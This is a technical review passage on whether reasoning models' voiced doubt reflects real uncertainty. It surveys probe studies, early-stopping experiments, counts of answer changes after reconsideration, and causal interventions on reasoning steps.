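Boppana and colleagues also asked whether voiced doubt goes with real uncertainty. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to search each trace for three kinds of "inflection point": backtracking ("no, that's wrong"), realisations ("aha" moments) and reconsiderations ("let me reconsider", "hmm"). They then picked out the high-confidence traces, in which the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. These made up 215 of 522 traces for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and 124 of 514 for GPT-OSS. The table shows the number of inflection points per 100 steps, where a step is a paragraph of the trace.

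| Inflection point | DeepSeek-R1, high confidence | DeepSeek-R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, high confidence | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Boppana and colleagues' counts support a weaker claim than their abstract, which says that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. Per step, the models voiced doubt about half as often in high-confidence traces as in the others. The paper's overall rates, 3.8 inflection points per 100 steps for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.9 for GPT-OSS, imply that roughly 15% and 10% of all inflection points, respectively, fell in high-confidence traces. Those shares are low partly because the high-confidence traces were shorter. The comparison group also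 includes every trace in which the probe's confidence ever fell below 90%, even if the shift was small.

Doubt is therefore more common on questions where the probe's readings are less confident, so it tracks uncertainty across questions. But a hard question could produce both more doubt and less confident readings without any particular "wait" responding to uncertainty at that moment. A trace that starts at 60% and reaches 99% by step 5 also counts as less confident, so a "wait" at step 20 would count as a sign of real uncertainty even though the answer had been readable for 15 steps.

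Gemini's instructions for finding inflection points were to be conservative and flag only "genuine course changes", which may also have biased the result. Gemini may not have counted a routine "let me double-check" that led straight back to the same answer, which is the kind of passage that would be performative. If such passages are more common when the model is confident, the true difference between the two groups is smaller than the table shows.

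A better test is whether doubt occurs near changes in the probe's reading within a trace. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of 20% in the probability of the leading option from one step to the next, and checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on MMLU-Redux, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, but on GPQA-Diamond reconsiderations were less common after a shift.

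Boppana and colleagues also tested whether shifts tend to follow inflection points, which bears more directly on whether doubt changes anything. In DeepSeek-R1, shifts were hardly more common after an inflection point than elsewhere, on either set of questions. In GPT-OSS, inflection points did seem to come before shifts. All these patterns changed substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent local relationship.

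If the DeepSeek-R1 pattern on MMLU-Redux is real, some of the model's reconsiderations reflect a change that has already happened in its activations. Such a passage would be an accurate sign of uncertainty but would do little to determine the answer.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

A probe can also predict whether an answer is correct, which is a different question from which answer is coming. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, did this for answers that a model reaches partway through its trace. They split each trace wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", so most pieces after the first begin with voiced doubt. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the true one. The probe took the last layer's activations at the last token of the piece, e, and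 computed a single probability:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

The first set of weights, W₁, combines the activations, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second set, W₂, reduces the results to one score, and σ converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best settings and often ended up with a plain linear probe. Their probe reads activations at the point where the model has just finished stating an answer, whereas the attention probe of Boppana and colleagues had to draw on many tokens.

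Zhang and colleagues measured a probe's success by the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For an 8-billion-parameter distilled model, this was 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME, though the test had only 30 problems. The probes did not always work well on other subjects. One trained on school arithmetic scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles, so part of what it had learned was specific to arithmetic.

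The probe could also predict correctness before the model stated the answer. On competition mathematics, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway and 79% at its best. But about 77% of the answers in this data were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would have been about 77% accurate. The measure based on random pairs isn't inflated by this imbalance, and it also rose towards the end of the piece.

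A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly even when the model can't yet give its final answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a chat model's reasoning would end in a correct answer, using data in which half of the answers were correct. For Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, the probe was right 76.4% of the time before the model wrote any reasoning and 75.9% at the end. But when they stopped the model halfway through its reasoning on 100 problems and asked for an answer, it matched the final one only 28 times. When they stopped it 99% of the way through, it matched 57 times.

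A correctness probe can predict success from how hard a question looks, even if the activations don't encode the answer. So a probe that works at the start of a reasoning trace does not show that the answer was already fixed. An answer probe can also assign high probability to a wrong answer, so a confident prediction does not show that the answer is correct.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

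If a confident probe reading means the answer is fixed, stopping the model at that point should not lower its accuracy. Stopping early works only if the probe is calibrated, so that, for example, predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The probes for DeepSeek-R1 were well calibrated on both MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. The probe for GPT-OSS was calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

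Boppana and colleagues stopped each trace as soon as the probe reached 95% and took the probe's prediction as the answer:

| Model and questions | Tokens saved (%) | Accuracy, as a share of accuracy with the full trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4 | 100.8 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 61.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1 | 98.2 |

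On MMLU-Redux, stopping early lost about one correct answer in thirty for DeepSeek-R1 and one in twenty for GPT-OSS, which is roughly the loss to expect at 95% confidence. The slight gain on GPQA-Diamond is about one question. Most of the text that the rule cut off therefore made no difference to the answer, but some of it helped. Boppana and colleagues point out that continuing can be rational for a confident model if only accuracy counts.

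Zhang and colleagues stopped an 8-billion-parameter distilled model when their probe predicted that an intermediate answer was likely to be correct. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of attempts reduced tokens by about as much, but accuracy was up to five points lower than with the probe. Since a new attempt usually begins with a phrase like "wait" or "double-check", many of the cuts removed doubt about an answer that the probe had rated as probably right, and on average that doubt did not help.

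Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary answer or its final answer. On MATH-500, stopping at the first "final" reading saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five such readings in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On new tasks, the probe reported a final answer too soon in up to 21% of traces for Qwen3-14B. Its training labels came from forced answers, so it probably also learned some of that method's errors.

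A model's activations do not always give a better signal than its provisional answers. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compared a linear probe with a rule that reads provisional answers, but did not count the compute needed to obtain those answers. On MATH-500, the probe saved 14.1% of the tokens, the rule saved 25.2%, and a fixed budget saved 13.7%. The paper tested one linear probe on one model, and Boppana and colleagues also found linear probes weak.

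### From readable to decided

The savings show that a confident reading usually predicts the final answer. There are several ways this could happen without the model having decided.

A large probe can memorise its training data, in which case a high score is weak evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech, and also trained the same probes on random labels. Each word in the vocabulary had one random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a gap of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points, so its score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model.

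*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels of this kind make a strange task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible probe only memorises each word's label. The size of the gap is therefore only a rough guide.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it predicted the final answer 28.2% of the time, which is chance. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because random labels for the training questions give no help with new questions, so even a probe that had memorised every label would have scored at chance. The probe trained on the real answers scored 88.0% on questions it had never seen, which is better evidence. High accuracy on the training questions would not have been enough. When Han and colleagues made their probes larger,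 accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30% to 96%, while accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 16% and 19%.

Even if a probe hasn't memorised answers, it may detect which answer the question makes likely. On an easy exam question, almost any competent model would pick the same option as DeepSeek-R1, because both are usually right. The activations might encode that one option looks right while the model still has to check it. The monitor doesn't control for this, because it was told not to solve the question.

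One control is to train a classifier on the text alone and see how much the activations add. Afzal and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018. For Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, BERT correctly predicted whether the model would succeed 69.1% of the time before any reasoning, compared with 76.4% for the probe. For Mistral-7B on algebra problems, BERT did slightly better than the probe between 60% and 90% of the way through the reasoning. Afzal and colleagues noticed that when Mistral failed, it often wrote that the answer options must be wrong, which BERT could pick up.

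The same control can remove the apparent evidence for an early decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose whether to act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 at reading the decision from the activations, where 0.5 is chance, and a classifier given only the text scored 0.631. The probe reached 0.976 only at the very end.

The wording of the trace can also show how far the reasoning has progressed. *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that words such as "hmm", "okay" and "another" change in frequency after the final answer appears. A probe that has to detect when the model has finished, like that of Scalena and colleagues, might partly be responding to this change in style.

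Another control uses questions that the model gets wrong, because there the model's answer and the correct answer differ. Han and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on exam questions. On the 102 questions the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the probe was detecting something about this model's answer. But the model may still have favored a plausible wrong option from the start and never seriously tested it.

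Later in a trace, the answer may already be in the text, where a probe can pick it up. So Han and colleagues looked at positions before the trace had mentioned any option letter. The probe was still 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. On questions where they could compare positions before and after the first mention of the final answer, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 90.0%, so the written answer helped the probe but was not its only source. Copying the most recent letter in the text was much less accurate than using the probe.

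Their synthetic puzzles gave a very different result. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B wrote its answer in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was at chance (18.2%). It reached 85.7% one token before the answer and fell to 38.9% two tokens after. Researchers who tested the probe only near the end would have found the answer easy to read and could have mistaken a signal about the next word for a decision.

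A low score needs its own control, because the probe may just be too weak. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations at positions where the probe had scored 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%. The probe then found the answer 97.5% of the time with the full signal, 31.7% with a tenth of it and 24.9% with a thirtieth. So it could detect a fairly faint signal, at least in the form they added. The score also depends on how much of the trace the probe is given. With a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, Han and colleagues gave their probe only 64 tokens at a time, and a quarter of the way through the trace it was barely above chance. Boppana and colleagues used the full text so far with a model of the same size and averaged 64.5%.

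The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. Researchers can test for it by changing the information and checking whether the output changes to match. Dalton tried this with addition, where probes could read the carry, the digit that moves to the next column. Steering along the probe's directions did not control the carry. Swapping a learned part of the activations between two sums produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. Replacing the activations at eight tokens before the calculation never produced the predicted answer. Dalton notes that the interventions may have missed the right place, so the model could still use the carry.

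Dalton applies the same caution to Boppana and colleagues' work. An answer that a probe can read early may not be the one the model would give if stopped, may change during later computation, and may not cause the final answer. On MMLU-Redux, the forced answers largely rule out the first possibility, since the model could usually give its final answer early, but they don't rule out the other two.

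Han and colleagues also changed the activations directly in their puzzles. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from just before it named another candidate. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone. The candidate that a probe could read at that point strongly affected the next few words but had almost no effect on the answer.

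## How often reconsideration changes the answer

Even when a probe can read an answer before the model voices doubt, the doubt might lead the model to a different answer. Comparing the answers before and after each stated reconsideration in finished traces tests this directly. The change rate is the share of reconsiderations where the two answers differ. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between backtracking and nearby shifts in their probe's readings, but changes in the written answer are easier to count than those shifts.

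### The four outcomes

A researcher first marks every candidate answer, meaning each place where the trace states an answer to the question. Between one candidate and the next, the answer may change from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another, or it may stay the same.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 900 right, and then checks every answer:

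| First answer | Right after the check | Same wrong answer | New wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (900) | 895 | – | 5 |
| Wrong (100) | 20 | 70 | 10 |

The check changes 35 of 1,000 answers, a change rate of 3.5%. It repairs a fifth of the model's errors and raises accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The check looks fairly useful by its repair rate, although its change rate alone would suggest that it does almost nothing.

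Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the check repairs, s the share of wrong answers that it swaps for other wrong ones, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then:

change rate = (1 − p)(r + s) + pb
gain in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pb

Checking raises accuracy only if r is more than p/(1 − p) times b. At 90% accuracy, the model must repair wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones. In the example, the rates are 20% and 0.56%, so the repair rate is about 36 times the break rate and checking raises accuracy.

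*REIN* (2026) reports counts for a model trained to review its draft answers and to abstain when they are unreliable. The model repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and broke 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). These 104 cases are only 3.2% of all drafts, but the repair rate is about twelve times the break rate. Because there were about 3.3 right drafts for each wrong one, repairs outnumber breaks whenever that ratio is above 3.3.

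### What a low change rate can show

A low change rate does not by itself show that reconsideration is performative. Suppose a model assigns each answer a 95% probability of being correct, is right 95% of the time, and then runs a perfect check. It should change its answer in only 5% of cases. The other 95% of checks confirm the answer, even though the model's estimate beforehand gave each answer a 5% chance of being wrong.

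A revision rate of exactly 5% doesn't rule out performative reconsideration either. The model might be certain of 90 answers in every 100 and only 50% sure of the other ten, which also makes it right 95% of the time. A perfect check would then change five of the ten uncertain answers and none of the rest. The overall rate would be the expected 5%, but any doubt the model voiced about the 90 certain answers would be performative.

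If the change rate is well below the share of wrong first answers, the checks must be missing errors, but the rate doesn't show why. The model may have settled on its answers before the checks began, or it may have genuinely checked them and repeated the misunderstanding that caused the error. Any count of changes should therefore be reported with at least the accuracy of the first answers.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

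Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied repeated checking as a waste of computation in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3, it produced 13 solutions. The first took 39 of the response's 901 tokens. Later ones checked the sum by subtraction and redid it in binary and in Roman numerals.

They then took QwQ-32B-Preview's and DeepSeek-R1's responses to three sets of mathematics problems and split each response into solutions, each with an explicit answer. In more than 92% of the responses that reached the correct answer at any point, the first solution was already correct. This figure doesn't measure how often the answer changed, because it leaves out responses that never reached the correct answer and ignores correct answers that the model later dropped. In the remaining responses, less than 8%, the model needed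 a later solution to get the answer right.

Both models wrote more solutions for easier problems. One averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.0 on the two hardest, and the other averaged 4.6 and 3.9. The second solution often checked the answer with the same method as the first, and the third more often used a new one. A check that repeats the method is more likely to repeat the mistake, so some of these checks probably had little chance of changing a wrong answer.

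### First answers and final answers

The most thorough count is by Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competitions. They used a language model to extract every candidate answer from each trace, line by line. People checked 426 of these records and accepted about 94%.

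Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%. They conclude that reflections mainly confirm the first answer.

Counting every restatement of an answer makes the change rate look lower than it would be for stated reconsiderations alone. The language model was instructed to record all restatements, so a trace with "x = 12" on one line and "therefore the answer is 12" on the next contains an unchanged reflection, even though the second line expresses no doubt. Models also restate answers more on easy problems. The average trace had 5.6 candidates on MATH-500 and 3.4 to 3.7 on the two AIME sets.

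Comparing the first candidate with the final answer avoids this problem, because each trace then counts once. Averaging Kang and colleagues' figures over the eight models gives:

| Dataset | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net share of first errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 5 |
| AMC | 88.5 | 89.0 | 5 |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2 | 75.1 | 19 |
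| MATH-500 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 42 |

On MATH-500, the text after the first answer removed about two fifths of the errors, even though only a tiny share of reflections were corrective. With 5.6 candidate answers per trace, there are 4.6 reflections, so a net correction in fewer than one reflection in a hundred is enough to raise accuracy by 3.8 points.

The 42% figure may be too high. If the language model mislabeled an intermediate result as the first candidate, the trace would appear to start with a wrong answer and then correct it. Only about 9% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so even a few such mistakes would noticeably raise the figure.

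The AIME 2024 result is stronger evidence against the idea that reconsideration works. More than a quarter of first answers were wrong, and perfect checks would have changed all of those, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The models may have offset some corrections by changing right answers to wrong ones, but their checks still missed most of the errors on these problems.

Comparisons between models also depend on the measure. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the strongest of the eight, gained about 1.5 points after its first answer, while a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 2.8. But DeepSeek-R1-0528 started with far fewer errors and removed 14% of them, compared with 7% for the Llama model.

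### Training and stopping at the first answer

Reasoning models learn from long traces full of checks, and Kang and colleagues tested whether this training makes them better at correcting themselves. They took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. After each cut, the model that had written the trace ended its reasoning and gave its answer. They then fine-tuned two chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set of traces. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered about twice as many problems as the set with the longest.

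With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six candidate answers per trace were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on one. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later reflection accounted for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, including 1.15 from reflection. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra checks expose the model to several ways of solving a problem, which helps it get the first answer right.

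Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training traces in which the model corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. This made no clear difference to the chance that a wrong candidate would lead to a right one, which stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. In the formulas above, training raised p much more than r. That lowers the change rate, because a model with fewer wrong first answers has fewer to change. A falling change rate during training therefore need not mean that the checks are becoming more performative.

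If reflections rarely help, stopping at the first candidate answer should lower accuracy only slightly. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This reduced token use by 29.9% and average accuracy by 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%. They also used a second small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection might help, and let some traces continue to the third candidate based on its predictions. With this addition, token use fell by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points.

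On MATH-500, stopping at the first candidate answer lowered accuracy by only three points, from 97.4% to 94.4%, but this more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The text that Kang and colleagues removed contained the checks that had caught over half of the errors in the first candidate answers.

### How the definition moves the count

Forced answers change much more often than the candidate answers a model writes on its own, because they also pick up half-finished calculations. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Qwen3-4B's forced answer switched 7.2 times per trace on problems with numerical answers and 3.6 times on multiple-choice questions. Counting only new answers that lasted for several sentences reduced these figures to 1.6 and 0.6.

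The type of task matters at least as much. Before this smoothing, Qwen3-4B's forced answer stayed the same throughout the trace for 59% of multiple-choice questions, 19% of numerical problems and 98% of tasks that required choosing a software tool. GPT-OSS-20B kept the same answer throughout for at most 10% of the numerical problems. Most of these early changes are ordinary problem-solving, unrelated to voiced doubt.

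Checking the answer more often also finds more changes. Zhou, Rong and Lin looked for traces that had a correct answer early on but ended with a wrong one. In the same 240 traces, they found five when they forced an answer every 1,024 or 512 tokens and seven when they forced one every 256.

A count of changed answers misses corrections that the model makes before its first candidate answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes a model that adds up molecular weights, writes "16 + 13 = 31?", and then corrects the sum to 45. When models explicitly corrected a step like this, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%.

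How often doubt changes the answer therefore depends on where the doubt appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the correct answer in two 32-billion-parameter models and found that it often jumped sharply at one point. A "wait" before the jump more often led to an attempt to revise the reasoning, while one after it more often led to another check of a decision the model had already made. Pooling all the "waits" in a trace will give a higher change rate than counting only those after an answer.

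*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) counted changes of approach and found that QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 abandoned one line of thought for another, often with the word "alternatively", more on harder problems and in responses that ended wrong. Chen and colleagues and Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found more repeated answers on easier problems. These findings could both hold if a model tries several approaches to a hard problem before it has any answer, but gets the answer to an easy problem at once and keeps restating it.

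### Shifts in reasoning and accuracy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for the "aha moments" that DeepSeek-AI had reported. They analysed more than a million traces, mostly from small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that they trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles to free a car.

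A passage counted as a shift only if it contained both a phrase like "wait" and a real revision, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier idea. GPT-4o judged whether there was a revision, and the researchers recorded uncertain cases as no shift. This definition excludes checks that confirm the answer, so the count would leave out the unchanged reflections that make up most of Kang and colleagues' data.

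Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 723,200 of the traces. Its accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in the others.

That gap sounds devastating, but most of it comes from mixing the three tasks. The model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles, and it was there that it shifted most often:

| Task | Traces with a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) |
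|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| MATH-500 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

About five in six of the shifts were in Rush Hour puzzles. Even if shifts had made no difference to accuracy within any task, traces with a shift would have been only about 5% accurate overall.

On MATH-500, the gap is still 18 points. It shrinks to about 8 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare traces for the same problem, so more than half of it arises because shifts are more common on problems that are hard for the model. The remaining 8 points don't show that shifts do harm, because a model is more likely to change course when an attempt is going badly, and such an attempt would probably have failed anyway. Measuring the effect of a shift would require knowing how the same attempt would have ended without it.

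The crossword result is too unstable to count as evidence against this. The paper reports that accuracy was 10 points higher with a shift in one analysis but 6 points lower in another analysis of the same number of crossword traces.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that shifts looked less harmful, but not reliably helpful, when the model was uncertain, which is when reconsideration ought to help most. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They compared the most uncertain fifth of traces in each task with the rest. On MATH-500, traces with a shift were less accurate than traces without one, by 7.4 points in the uncertain group and 22.9 points in the rest. The 7.4-point gap was not statistically significant once they controlled for the problem. On crosswords, the difference in the uncertain group was close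 to zero.

Reconsideration did help when the researchers forced it by running the model again with the added line "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains on uncertain cases. The second run turned 50,574 wrong answers right and 23,500 right answers wrong. If it had only resampled answers at the same accuracy, these two numbers would have been about equal.

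The same counts show that the model corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers and changed 22.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. It gained overall because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong. At those rates, a model that started with 90% accuracy would lose about 18 percentage points. On crosswords, 5,380 answers improved and 5,004 got worse, so the second run brought almost no net gain.

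These results may not carry over to large reasoning models. The prompts invited the models to reconsider and limited their mathematics responses to 750 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model normally writes. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but they report its rate of shifts as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. Its accuracy without a shift was 54%, while Chen and colleagues measured 96.4% overall. This gap suggests that something in the set-up prevented the model from reasoning as it usually does.

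### Whether further reasoning does harm

Kang and colleagues found small net gains after the first answer, but Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* that later solutions do more harm than good. They compared the first solution in a trace with the later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. In all ten pairings of model and dataset, later solutions changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the figures were 15.5% for right to wrong and 5.4% for wrong to right. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same model's accuracy on the same competition rose by 2.9 points after its first answer.

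Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Jiang and colleagues exclude every case in which both the first and the later solutions are right. In the invented example, this would remove 895 of the 1,000 answers, and the five broken answers would be 4.8% of the remainder instead of 0.5% of the total. The exclusion raises the measured rates of both harm and repair, but it can't make harm more common than repair.

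A more likely reason for the opposite result is that a later solution is not always the final answer. A model can reach a right answer, try another method, get a wrong one, and go back to the first. Comparing solutions might then show harm that comparing final answers would not.

Jiang and colleagues' results support this reading. If their percentages described final answers, discarding the later solutions should have raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 by about four points. But when they stopped the model early to do this, accuracy only rose from 61.1% to 61.3%. Across their models and datasets, discarding later solutions almost never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points. These results are good evidence that later solutions are mostly useless, but do little to show that they are harmful.

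Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also report that longer thinking can make answers worse. They made two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models think for a set number of tokens, adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. On 60 AIME problems, accuracy for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. They report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, right answers turned wrong more often than wrong answers turned right. On easy MATH-500 problems, this happened from about 2,000 tokens.

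The counts behind this claim don't match their description. Zhou, Ling and colleagues say each budget's figure includes all changes from that budget up to 16,000 tokens. Such a total cannot grow as the starting point moves later, but their count of right answers turned wrong grows from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000. The fall in accuracy at the end is also small, about half a problem out of 60.

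Their examples are more convincing. They read 80 cases in which a right answer turned wrong, and in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one example of reconsideration that was not performative, the model had the correct answer to a counting problem, 220. It then wrote that it should double-check, decided that it had counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198.

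Zhou, Rong and Lin offer another explanation for falling accuracy. Models usually finish easy problems early and get them right, so the traces still running after several thousand tokens are mostly for hard problems. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points over that range, but the loss of easy problems lowered the group's accuracy by 16.8 points. This effect could explain why Zhou, Ling and colleagues saw the same decline in traces that were long without any forcing, but it can't explain their main result, because there they forced every problem to every length.

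To measure the harm from further reasoning directly, Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 points in traces where the small model had reached a correct answer, chosen without looking at how the trace ended. They continued the reasoning four times from each point, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. Even a rule with access to the correct answers that stopped every trace at the best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for one with 7 billion parameters, so further reasoning did little harm overall.

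The damage was also very uneven. At 348 of the 379 points, the model kept the correct answer in all four continuations, but at the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, it kept the answer only 47.9% of the time. The average of 3.6 percentage points therefore combines many answers that hardly ever changed with a few that were close to a coin toss. Doubt about those few is not performative, because the answer was not yet fixed. Four continuations are too few to tell which individual answers were fixed, since an answer with a 20% chance of changing each time would stay the same in all four 41% of the time.

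## Removing, altering and resampling the steps that voice doubt

Counting how often a model changes its answer after voicing doubt doesn't show what it would have answered without the doubt. If the answer changes after a "wait", the doubt may have exposed an error, or the model may have been about to switch anyway. If the answer stays the same, the check may have done nothing, or it may have kept the model from dropping a correct answer later.

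A correlation between a sentence and an answer does not show that the sentence affected the answer. According to *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), two distilled models were less accurate on AIME problems when they used words like "wait" and "hmm" more often, but hard problems could cause both the doubt and the errors. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) describe a model that screens job applications. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time, yet it has almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text has already settled it.

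An intervention can measure a step's causal effect, which is the difference between the distributions of answers with and without the step when everything before it is the same. In the train example, an experimenter could continue the trace 100 times from just after "Let me double-check" and 100 times with something else in its place. If 95 of the first set and 80 of the second end in 17:15, the doubt raises the probability of that answer by 15 percentage points.

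When there are many possible answers, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole distributions. If P(a) is the probability of answer a with the step and Q(a) the probability without it, then

KL = sum over all answers of Q(a) × ln(Q(a) / P(a))

If two answers have probabilities of 95% and 5% with the step and 80% and 20% without it, the measure is 0.14. If the probabilities without the step were 94% and 6%, it would be 0.001. The measure is zero when the step makes no difference, and it doesn't show whether the effect was good or bad.

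The result depends on what replaces the step, and on whether the model then has to answer at once or can keep reasoning.

### Altering the numbers in a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how each sentence of a trace affects the answer the model gives if stopped right after that sentence. They added a random offset between −3 and 3 to the sentence's numbers, or deleted the sentence if it had none. They then appended "The final result is" and recorded the model's probability for the answer that the full trace leads to.

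They made this comparison twice for each sentence. With the earlier text intact, it shows whether the model needs the sentence. With the numbers in the earlier text altered as well, it shows whether the sentence can still lead the model to the answer when the rest of the trace points elsewhere. The True Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two differences:

TTS = ½ × (|difference with earlier text intact| + |difference with earlier text altered|)

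In an invented example, the model gives its answer a probability of 98% after the original check and 97% after the altered one when the earlier text is intact. When the earlier text is altered, the figures are 60% and 20%. The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205, so the model didn't need the check but could use it. If both figures in the second pair had been 20%, the score would have been 0.005. Zhao and colleagues treat steps at or below that level as "decorative", meaning they contribute almost nothing to the answer.

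The second comparison partly addresses the case of a valid check on a correct sum, which never changes the answer.

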